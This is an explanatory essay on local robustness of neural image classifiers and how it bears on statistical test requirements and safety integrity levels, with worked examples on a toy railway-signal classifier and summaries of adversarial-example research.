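# Local robustness of neural classifiers and its use in choosing tests for safety assurance

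## Classifiers, small input changes and the tests a safety claim needs

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph from a camera on a train "stop" or "proceed", depending on the signal in the picture. Many image classifiers are neural networks, which learn the rule connecting pictures to labels from examples. A classifier is locally robust at a given photograph if small changes to that photograph do not change its label. Neural networks often lack this property. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an example in which changing one pixel in an image of a green traffic light made a network classify it as red.

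Safety engineers care about local robustness partly because of errors like that one. They also care because showing by tests alone that a classifier rarely errs takes a very large number of labelled images. Fewer might be enough if an engineer could show that the classifier gives the same label to every image close to a tested one.

### From pixel values to a label

A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels reaches the classifier as a list of 10,000 numbers, each between 0 for black and 1 for white. The network passes this list through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and in the most common design replaces a negative sum with zero. In Huang and colleagues' toy network, the inputs are 0 and 1. A unit with weights 4 and 1 computes 4·0 + 1·1 = 1 and passes on 1, while a unit with weights 0 and −2 computes −2 and passes on 0. The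 last layer produces a class score for each label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

So the network is a function from pixel values to scores, followed by a comparison of those scores. If "stop" scores 2.1 and "proceed" scores 1.9, the label is "stop", but the label alone doesn't show how close the scores were. Any change to the pixels that lowers the "stop" score and raises the "proceed" score by a little over 0.1 each flips the label.

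Developers set the weights by training. They collect pictures with known labels, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights until the network labels as many of those pictures correctly as it can. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, notes that when a system trained this way mistakes a cat for a dog, there is no line of code to correct, and some errors will always remain. Testers can still measure how frequent the errors are. To do this, the developers freeze the weights and run the network on a test set of labelled pictures that were not used in training. Scores on the training pictures are not a reliable guide, because a network can fit those closely and still do badly on new ones.

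### How far apart two inputs are

Defining a "small change" requires a measure of distance, usually a norm. If a two-pixel picture changes from (0.50, 0.20) to (0.53, 0.24), the pixel values differ by 0.03 and 0.04. The L∞ distance is the largest single difference, here 0.04. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. All inputs within a stated distance ε of a given input form its perturbation ball. With two pixels, the L∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2ε and the L2 ball is a disc of radius ε.

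The choice of norm matters much more for real pictures. Brightening every pixel of the 10,000-pixel image by 0.01 gives an L2 distance of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. Turning only one black pixel white also gives an L2 distance of 1. In L∞, the first change has size 0.01 and the second has size 1. A statement that a label stays the same under "changes up to 0.05" is therefore meaningless unless the author names the norm.

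### The mix of inputs in use

A classifier's error rate depends on the mix of inputs it receives. In Wiesbrock's example, a system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures and measures 94% accuracy. A second tester reverses the proportions and measures 86%. Both counted correctly, but in Germany, where the system will be used, there are about four cats for every three dogs, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%.

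A system's operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs it will receive in use. For a fixed profile, the failure probability per input, p, summarises how reliable the classifier is. It is the chance that the classifier mislabels the next input drawn from the profile. For the cats and dogs, p is 0.093. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes the same kind of quantity, the probability of failure per demand, as a general measure for systems as different as self-driving vehicles and nuclear power plants.

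### How many error-free tests bound the failure probability

Suppose an assessor draws n test images independently from the operational profile and the classifier labels every one correctly. How large could p still be? A single image comes out right with probability 1 − p. Because the draws are independent, all n come out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The assessor looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

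(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms on both sides gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so n · p ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If p were larger than about 3/n, the chance of a clean run would have been less than one in twenty. The assessor can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that this particular classifier is good. When a classifier's true p is above the bound that the assessor wants to show, the procedure passes it at most one time in twenty.

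Medical statisticians use the same formula. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the exact version, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect, and warn against concluding from a small trial that a treatment is harmless. In *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, Braband and Schäbe (2022) apply the rule to classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions. The assessor treats the trained and frozen network as a black box. If it classifies all n cases in a representative sample correctly, the probability of a wrong decision is at most 3/n, with 95% confidence.

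To show that p is at most 0.0001, or one error in ten thousand inputs, the assessor needs n = 3/0.0001 = 30,000 labelled tests without an error. (The exact equation gives 29,956.) The number of tests grows tenfold for each tenfold reduction in the target error rate, so a target of one error in a million requires three million tests.

These numbers are also the best case. If one test fails, the same reasoning gives a bound of about 4.7/n, and the assessor needs about 47,000 images for the original target. Even a classifier with a true p of 0.00005, twice as good as required, gets through 30,000 tests without an error only about 22% of the time. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number of tests needed to accept such a classifier reliably while still rejecting one that only just misses the target. With the risk of each wrong verdict set at 5%, the formula gives roughly 315,000 tests.

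### Where the targets come from

In railways and many other industries, engineers express how reliable a safety function must be as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, a scale defined in IEC 61508, the basic international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. They set the level through a risk analysis, which considers what happens if the function fails and whether anything else would prevent the harm. A driver-assistance function that a human can always override normally gets no SIL, as Braband and Schäbe note, whereas autonomous driving would need one. On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is at SIL 4 and the vehicle door control is at SIL 3, according to Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*.

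Each level has a limit on dangerous failures, measured per use for functions that act only occasionally and per hour for functions that run continuously. The limits below come from Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, and the amounts of testing follow from the rule of three.

| Level | Failures per use, at most | Error-free uses needed | Failures per hour, at most | Failure-free hours needed |
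|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

The target of 0.0001 is thus the SIL 4 limit for a function in occasional use. The 300 million hours for continuous operation would take a single unit about 34,000 years. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, also give 300 million hours for SIL 4. For SIL 1 they ask for 3 million hours, ten times the value in the table, and add that such quantities are hard to accumulate in practice.

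The classifier can be allotted only part of the failure limit for the whole function, because the hardware can fail too. But one wrong label need not be a dangerous failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an aircraft system that has to recognise a runway sign while taxiing. The limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation. The system confirms a sign after detecting it in a minimum number of images, so it can miss the sign in some images and still confirm it. By the rule of three, an assessor would need 15,000 independent taxi operations without a missed sign to support that limit.

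Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain that the standards also use the SIL to prescribe measures against software faults. They argue that this scheme hardly carries over to machine learning, and they favour assurance cases. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A run of 30,000 tests without a failure would be evidence for one step in that argument, showing that p is below its limit. Braband and Schäbe expect tests or operating experience to suffice for that step only at low levels such as SIL 1, and think that higher levels will usually need an analytical proof. The matter is still open in railways, since Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that AI is used there only for functions that are not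 safety-critical.

### What makes a test expensive

A camera can record 30,000 pictures in under an hour, but those pictures would not be independent. Patel and Jung (2026) met this problem in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, which uses nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. To show that at most 1% of the cars reported by a laser-based detector were false alarms, they needed at least 299 independent units without a false alarm. The validation part of nuScenes holds 6,019 frames, but these come from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, and neighbouring frames, half a second apart, show the same objects from almost the same place. If each scene counts as one unit, there are too few. On this reading, the 30,000 cases in the rule of three are closer to separate occasions, each of which somebody has to drive to, than to frames.

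Railways are particularly short of data. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues attribute the difficulty of collecting varied data to the infrastructure, privacy and the rarity of unusual situations. Hunter (2025), in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, reports that researchers have resorted to pictures from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Every picture also needs a correct label, and Wiesbrock says that obtaining enough labels for statistical purposes is usually very time-consuming. At one minute per picture, labelling 30,000 pictures takes 500 hours.

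Testing for rare events takes even more pictures. Suppose a person stands on the track in one picture out of 10,000. A representative set of 30,000 pictures then contains about three with a person, so a test without errors is almost no evidence that the classifier finds people. An assessor who wants to bound the error rate at 0.0001 for pictures with a person needs 30,000 of them, which means searching about 300 million pictures collected at the natural rate. The total grows in the same way whenever the limit has to hold for each group separately. Wiesbrock describes a detector that misses light-skinned people with probability 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people with probability 2 × 10⁻⁸. With equal numbers of both, the average is about 10⁻⁸, so the detector would roughly meet a limit of 10⁻⁸ even though dark-skinned people bear nearly all the risk.

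Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that a representative set is possible, because nobody can list all the pictures a camera might take and draw from the list at random. Dataset builders instead fill a quota for each category, often from internet searches, and the resulting mix can differ from the real one in ways that no one recorded. This objection is serious, because the derivation of 3/n depends on how the sample was collected. Goldman and Tsotsos also stress the number of possible pictures, at least 10⁴⁰⁰ by one estimate they quote, but that worry seems misplaced, because the number doesn't appear in the derivation. Braband and Schäbe are more hopeful, at least where data collection is easy to automate. A classifier can run on a system in service without acting on anything, so it receives the pictures that occur in use. They warn, however, that resampling pictures the assessor already has makes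 the test set larger only in name.

Braband and Schäbe also note in passing that if a classifier gets a test input wrong, it will get the same input wrong again in service, and very probably "similar" inputs too. The same might hold for correct answers. Software testers have long divided inputs into equivalence classes, sets on which they take a program to behave alike, and let one test stand for the whole set. A perturbation ball in which the label never changes looks like such a set. The question is whether an assessor who knows that the answer is stable around a tested picture may count that one test for the picture's neighbours too, and so need fewer than 30,000 tests.

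## What local robustness asserts and what it leaves out

Researchers use the word "robust" for several different findings about a tested picture's neighbours, and whether the picture can stand for those neighbours depends on which finding an engineer has established. A two-pixel camera can illustrate the differences. It points at a railway signal and records two brightness values between 0 and 1, x₁ for the red lamp and x₂ for the green lamp below it. A classifier scores "stop" as x₁, "proceed" as x₂ and "unlit" as a constant 0.4. It then picks the label with the highest score, as before.

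The engineer has three test pictures, all taken while the red lamp was on, so the right label for each is "stop". Picture A, (0.50, 0.20), shows a faint red lamp, and picture B, (0.60, 0.10), shows a clearer one. The classifier labels both "stop". In picture C, (0.30, 0.80), low sun shines on the green lens, and the classifier labels it "proceed".

### The definitions on three pictures

Let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives to input x. The classifier is locally robust at x with radius ε if

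f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance in the chosen norm, here L∞. For picture A and ε = 0.05, the red value ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 and the green value from 0.15 to 0.25. "Stop" keeps the highest score throughout, so the classifier is locally robust there. For ε = 0.15 the ball contains (0.38, 0.20), which the classifier labels "unlit". That input is a failure point, a perturbed input whose label differs from the label of the original, and a single one is enough to refute local robustness. A failure point that somebody found by deliberate search is an adversarial example. Huang and colleagues add the condition that a person would still give both pictures the same label.

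The robustness radius is the largest ε at which the classifier is locally robust at the input. For picture A it is 0.10, the distance at which "stop" and "unlit" tie. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls this quantity the maximal safe radius.

Some label changes matter less than others, so targeted local robustness requires only that one named label not appear in the ball. Around picture A, "proceed" first appears at a distance of 0.20, when the green value passes 0.4. At ε = 0.15 the classifier is therefore robust against "proceed", although it is not locally robust. If the train brakes for an unlit signal anyway, the targeted property may be all that safety requires. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) gives the example of a designer who tolerates a perturbed dog being classified as a cat but not as a truck.

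None of these definitions requires the predicted label to be correct, but astuteness does. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) defines a classifier as astute at an input with true label y if f(x′) = y for every x′ in the ball. It also defines the astuteness of a whole classifier as the probability that it is astute at an input drawn at random from a given distribution. This probability equals ordinary accuracy when ε = 0 and cannot rise as ε grows.

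*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that a perturbed input, drawn from a stated distribution within the ball, keeps the label of the original. Local robustness requires every input in the ball to keep it. If each pixel of picture A shifts by an amount drawn evenly between −0.15 and 0.15, the red value lies between 0.35 and 0.65. The label changes only in the lowest sixth of that range, so the probabilistic robustness is 5/6. If the shifts instead follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.05, cut off at the same limits, it is about 98%. The ball and the classifier are the same in both cases, so the percentage means little without its distribution.

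| | Picture A | Picture B | Picture C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label given (right label: "stop") | stop | stop | proceed |
| Robustness radius | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Locally robust at ε = 0.15 | no | yes | yes |
| No input labelled "proceed" within 0.15 | yes | yes | no |
| Astute at ε = 0.15 | no | yes | no |
| Probability that the label stays the same (even shifts) | 5/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that the label is right (even shifts) | 5/6 | 1 | 0 |

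The last two rows differ because researchers have not settled on one definition. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the classifier's label for the perturbed input with the true label, so picture C scores 0 under its definition and 1 under Zhao's, even though Zhao is an author of both works. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also include the true label in their definition of local robustness, which makes it astuteness in the terms used here. An assessor who receives a robustness figure has to find out which definition it uses.

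Global robustness is a requirement on all inputs of interest, not just chosen ones. One probabilistic version, which Zhao calls total statistical robustness, averages the local probability over the distribution of inputs. Picture C still counts as a success under this version, because each perturbed label is compared with the original label. The strict version requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label. No useful classifier can meet this requirement, as shown below.

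### Robustness is not correctness, confidence or accuracy

A classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is locally robust at every picture, with any radius in any norm, so it would pass every robustness check that ignores the true label. Picture C is a less extreme example of the same problem, and it has the largest radius of the three. An engineer who ranked the test pictures by robustness radius would trust the classifier most on picture C, where its error sends a train past a red signal.

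Confidence is also different from robustness. Many networks output a percentage with each label, which they compute by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For picture A, this gives "stop" a confidence of 38%. If a developer multiplies all three scores by 10, the confidence rises to 71%, and with a factor of 100 it exceeds 99.99%. Multiplying doesn't change the order of the scores, so every label stays the same and the robustness radius is still 0.10.

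Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small loss at an input while its scores change arbitrarily fast nearby. The margin is the lead of the right label's score over its strongest rival, and the loss is the penalty that training is meant to reduce. The proof constructs a classifier with two labels, scoring m − k·t for the right label and 0 for the other, where t is the distance moved from the input in one chosen direction. At the input, the margin is m and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), whatever the steepness k. With m = 10 and k = 1,000, the loss is below 0.00005, yet the right label loses its whole lead after a distance of 0.01.

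The theorem is about how steep the scores are, not whether the label changes. With m = 1,000 and k = 1,000, the scores are just as steep, but the label does not change within a distance of 1. However, m and k can be chosen independently, so the same construction can make the robustness radius arbitrarily small. The classifier is hand-made, so the proof is not evidence of how often trained networks behave this way. It does show that a high margin or a low loss alone is not enough to infer stability.

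The same work also measured the accuracy of trained networks with and without an attack. A network trained in the usual way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, labelled 99.36% of the test digits correctly. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, accuracy fell to 0.29%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 83.46% to 0.00% with changes of at most 8/255, or about 0.03, per pixel. The accuracies under attack are upper limits on astuteness, since the attack may have missed failure points. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to dismiss than the MNIST one, because a change of 0.3 is large, while 0.03 is only eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

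### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

A classifier that gives at least two different labels cannot be locally robust at every possible picture, however small ε is. Suppose it labels picture B "stop" and picture C "proceed", and the two are 0.7 apart. An equal blend of B and C is also a possible picture, and its label must differ from B's or C's. The blend and one of the originals therefore have different labels and are half as far apart as B and C. Repeating the step with each new pair keeps halving the distance. After ten steps, the two pictures are less than 0.001 apart, so the classifier is not locally robust at either of them with ε = 0.001. More steps produce such a pair for any smaller ε.

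The argument requires only that the input space be connected, meaning that a path without gaps joins any two inputs, so it isn't specific to neural networks. Inputs close enough to the decision boundary, where the label changes, cannot be locally robust. Image files store brightness in steps, so their input space has gaps, but the conclusion still holds if ε is at least one step. If we change B into C by one step in one pixel at a time, the label must change somewhere along the way.

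Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove this result in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. They fit a classifier to five training points on a line, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1.0 in the other. Standard software put the threshold at about 0.6946. An engineer who checks only the training points would find the classifier locally robust for every ε below 0.0054, the distance from 0.7 to the threshold, but at the threshold it fails for every ε. Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that testers who sample points from a dataset and declare a network robust are always wrong. They give VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, as an example, and call efforts to certify robustness futile.

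The classifier is still locally robust at 0.7 with radius 0.005, because the failure at 0.6946 lies outside that radius. The mistake is to infer from selected points that all the others are safe. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measured how wrong that inference can be, using a small digit classifier and pictures with a 3 × 3 square blackened in the middle. They looked for the confidence margin that a picture labelled "2" needs so that the black square can never turn it into a "3". Sampling pictures and checking each one suggested a margin about a third of the true value, which they found by an exact search over all inputs. The sample had missed the confidently classified pictures that fail. However, the exact search also covers meaningless pixel patterns that no camera would record, and they point out that there is generally no formal description of meaningful pictures that could be used to exclude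 these patterns.

The impossibility proof also does not establish how many inputs lie near the boundary. If inputs in the five-point example were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 1.1% would be within 0.0054 of the threshold. The boundary may run where no real pictures lie. Yang and colleagues prove that if pictures with different labels are far enough apart, there is a classifier that is astute at every real picture. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) notes that anyone who trains a classifier for this kind of robustness implicitly assumes that the training data lie away from the boundaries.

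Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate an appeal to the distribution of inputs. They reply that developers infer this distribution from a negligible fraction of the possible inputs, and that an unlikely input can still occur. The first objection is serious, and Goldman and Tsotsos raise the same difficulty about representative test sets. The second is weaker when the target is a failure probability, because an input that occurs once in a billion pictures adds at most one billionth to that probability.

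### Letting the classifier abstain

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, accept the impossibility and change the requirement. Their classifier may abstain by returning an extra label, ⊥. It is globally robust if no two inputs within ε of each other get different ordinary labels. A strip of abstentions then separates every pair of classes, so the boundary argument no longer applies.

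The method decides when to abstain by using a Lipschitz constant for each score, a limit on how much the score can change per unit of distance. In the two-pixel classifier this limit is 1 for "stop" and "proceed" and 0 for "unlit", whose score is constant. With ε = 0.04, the "stop" score can fall by 0.04 while "proceed" rises by 0.04, so the classifier answers "stop" only if that score beats "unlit" by more than 0.04 and "proceed" by more than 0.08. Picture A passes, since 0.50 exceeds both 0.44 and 0.28. For a picture with values (0.43, 0.20), the classifier abstains because 0.43 is less than 0.44. Passing this check proves local robustness at that input and radius. Such a proof is called a certificate, a term that also covers statistical guarantees with a stated confidence. Two inputs up to 0.08 apart that both pass must have the same label, because their midpoint is within 0.04 of each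 and so shares the label of both.

A classifier that always abstains also satisfies the definition. Leino and colleagues therefore report the share of test pictures for which the network's answer is both correct and certified. On MNIST they reached 63% with an L2 radius of 1.58, enough to turn two pixels from black to white. For the other 37% the network was wrong or abstained. Abstention also does not prevent the error on picture C, where "proceed" scores 0.80 and "stop" scores 0.30, so the classifier passes the check and certifies a wrong answer.

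Other researchers keep the ordinary labels and restrict the requirement to inputs that the network classifies confidently. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) proposes that an input classified with confidence above a threshold must share its label with every input within ε. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) consider this too strict in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. In their example, a network labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence, then labels it "cat" with 60% confidence after a few pixels change. If the system rejects every label below 80% confidence, it never uses the "cat" label. Their weaker, symmetric requirement forbids different labels for two inputs within ε of each other only when the network's confidence is above the threshold for both.

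Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the margin instead of a percentage, and search for the smallest margin above which no perturbation in the set changes the label. For the two-pixel classifier and ε = 0.04, this margin is 0.08, because the scores for "stop" and "proceed" can each move by 0.04. Multiplying the scores by 10 would raise it to 0.8 without changing any label, so the threshold has to be verified separately for each network. Current tools can do this only for small networks.

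Abstention and confidence thresholds both make a global guarantee possible by leaving some inputs out of it. An engineer then has to decide what the train does when it encounters those inputs. Braking at every unclear signal may be safe, but if the train brakes every few minutes, the operator will switch the system off.

### Which changes count

The perturbations so far have been balls in a norm, which are convenient mathematically but a poorer match for the changes that occur in camera images. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define a perturbation more generally, as a function with a range of allowed amounts. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, and a translation moves the whole image and fills the gap with black, whereas the L∞ ball lets each pixel change independently.

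If the light improves and both values of picture A rise by 0.5, they become (1.00, 0.70) and the label is still "stop", although the robustness radius in L∞ is only 0.10. If the camera tilts and the picture moves down by one pixel, the values become (0, 0.50) and the classifier labels the picture "proceed". A certificate for the L∞ ball with radius 0.05 is correct but does not cover this shift.

Enlarging the ball doesn't help. Moving a picture with a sharp black-white edge by one pixel turns some black pixels white, so an L∞ ball that includes the moved picture needs a radius of 1, which includes every possible picture. Even sensor noise can fall outside a small ball. If each of 10,000 pixels varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02, the noisy picture is typically about 2 away from the original in L2, and some pixel will almost certainly have changed by more than 0.07. That is outside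 the L∞ ball of radius 0.03 in the CIFAR-10 experiment, though a person would hardly notice the noise. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes more generally that blur, noise, rotation and changes of light preserve the true label even when they are large in these norms.

A ball can also be too large. Suppose a distant signal lamp fills one pixel. An L2 ball of radius 1 around the picture then contains pictures in which the lamp has gone out. A good classifier should change its answer for those pictures, so requiring local robustness over the whole ball would require it to mislabel them. Whoever chooses the perturbations must therefore judge that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball, and the classifier's stability is no evidence that it does.

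Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, specify natural changes directly. They randomly rotated each picture by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to three pixels in each direction. They then measured the picture's neighbour accuracy, which is the proportion of the original and its variants that the network labelled correctly. For example, if the network labels the original and four of five variants correctly, the neighbour accuracy is 5/6. A picture whose neighbour accuracy is below a chosen cut-off, such as 0.75, is a weak input, one with many failure points around it. In one test set, the network labelled two pictures of birds correctly, so both counted equally towards test accuracy. But it labelled rotated versions of one as an aeroplane, a cat and a dog, while it still labelled the other as a bird at the same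 angles.

Larger networks still have this problem. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large image models from OpenAI and Meta that many other applications build on. The models were generally not robust to nine kinds of everyday image change, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. These changes also lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on the models.

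Results for one kind of change only partly carry over to another. If a classifier is locally robust throughout a ball, its probabilistic robustness is 1 for every distribution inside that ball, but a classifier with high probabilistic robustness can still fail at any number of points. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 229 trained models. Training against the worst perturbation in a ball usually also improved results for random perturbations, but training for random perturbations came at the expense of worst-case robustness.

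Robustness transfers much less to perturbations outside the ball. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) examines classifiers for point clouds, the sets of 3D points that laser scanners produce. The classifiers were trained against certain perturbations, then tested on 15 types of corruption designed independently of that training. They improved only on types that resembled a training perturbation and left room for improvement. Added background points left the most room, but they resembled nothing in the training, and the classifiers did not improve on them.

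Naming a natural change such as fog does not fully settle the specification either, because test engineers usually simulate it. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 23 perturbation types, including snow, blur and several norms, and acknowledges that all of them are synthetic. A test with simulated snow shows only that a classifier withstands that simulation, and how closely the simulation resembles real snow has to be measured separately.

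## Why deep networks often change their answer under small perturbations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered this effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, that made the network give that label. They found a barely visible change for every picture they tried, on several networks. AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier at the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The typical change per pixel was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

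Random noise did much less harm than chosen changes. On a small digit classifier, chosen changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the digits. Szegedy and colleagues described the failure points as "pockets" that random sampling around a picture is unlikely to hit. They also found that changes computed for one digit classifier gave a smaller one a 20% error rate, and that many worked even on networks trained on a separate set of digits.

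An explanation therefore has to account for why chosen changes have such different effects from random ones, and why separately trained networks share failures. Researchers have proposed several compatible explanations.

### Many small effects add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even a plain weighted sum of the inputs can change its answer under small perturbations. The weakness therefore doesn't require scores that bend sharply between the training pictures, which researchers had first suspected was the cause in deep networks.

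Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and outputs "stop" if the sum exceeds a threshold. For one picture, the sum is 0.5 above the threshold. Changing every pixel by 0.01, upwards where the weight is negative and downwards where it is positive, lowers the sum by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0, twice the margin. A change of 0.005 per pixel, little more than one brightness step, is enough to bring the sum to the threshold.

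If the direction of each change is random instead, most of the effects cancel, and the sum typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a fiftieth of the margin. In general, with n pixels, an average weight of size m and a change of ε per pixel, the worst case moves the sum by ε·m·n and random signs move it by about ε·m·√n. The worst case is larger by a factor of about √n, which is 100 here, so a tester could add random noise to a picture many times without finding a failure that a deliberate search finds quickly.

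For a classifier that is a weighted sum, the calculation is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by 0.25. They then approximated multi-layer networks as weighted sums near each picture, and changed every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raised the loss. This single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the digits. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, as the error rate under attack stayed between 86% and 90%.

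The number of pixels alone does not explain the weakness, because the margin is also a sum over pixels. If each pixel of a "stop" picture contributed 0.1 in the direction of its weight, the margin would be 10 and the worst-case change would remove only a tenth of it. A margin of 0.5 means each pixel contributes only 0.005 on average. The linear account explains how small changes overcome such weak evidence, but not why training makes a network rely on it.

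### Distances in high dimensions

Other theorists look for the cause in the distribution of the inputs, which would make the weakness unavoidable for any classifier. Suppose the 10,000 pixels vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two such pictures are typically about 14 apart in L2. If a classifier mislabels one picture in a thousand, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all pictures lie within 0.31 of a mislabelled one. A change of that size, spread evenly, alters each pixel by about 0.003. If the error rate falls to one in a million, the distance given by the inequality grows only to 0.48.

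Results of this kind depend on the assumed distribution of inputs. If they held for photographs, even a very reliable classifier would have failure points near most inputs, which would be a problem for safety engineers. They may not hold, because pixels in a photograph do not vary independently. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pictures.

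Yang and colleagues examined a related theoretical example in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. One input value nearly always indicates the label, and the others are normally distributed around r for one label and −r for the other. The two classes overlap because normal distributions have infinite tails, and accuracy and robustness conflict only for perturbations of at least 2r. Yang and colleagues also cite calculations showing zero unavoidable error on standard image datasets at the usual perturbation sizes. The geometric argument is sound for noise-like data, but there is little evidence that it explains the failures on photographs.

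### Predictive patterns that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks rely on small differences, such as the 0.005 per pixel in the linear example, because those differences predict the label. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With the two labels written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average is still above zero after each picture receives the most damaging allowed perturbation. If the weighted sum in the linear example, measured from its threshold, averages 0.5 in the right direction, it is useful. A perturbation of 0.01 per pixel lowers that average to −0.5, so the sum is not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robustly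 useful.

To test whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. They gave each picture a random new label, then changed the picture slightly so that an ordinary network would give that label. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", with only an invisible perturbation linking it to that label. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. It labelled 63.3% correctly on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. Ordinary training gives 95.3% and 96.6%, respectively.

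In a harder version, the new label followed a fixed rule, so that every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned the visible content of those pictures would mislabel every ordinary dog. The new networks were still 43.7% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% accurate on Restricted ImageNet. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the new class.

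Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove these patterns. Using a network that already resisted perturbations, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated picture until the network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original picture. Ordinary training on the resulting pictures produced a classifier with good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance. The number of pixels and the training method were the same in both cases, so neither can fully explain the vulnerability.

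The account also explains why perturbations transfer between networks, since networks that learn from similar pictures would pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by transferred perturbations. One perturbation may therefore mislead two separately trained networks that receive the same camera picture, which makes a second network a weaker safeguard than a different kind of sensor. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) names brittleness as a source of failure in automated driving and mentions combining different sensors as one remedy.

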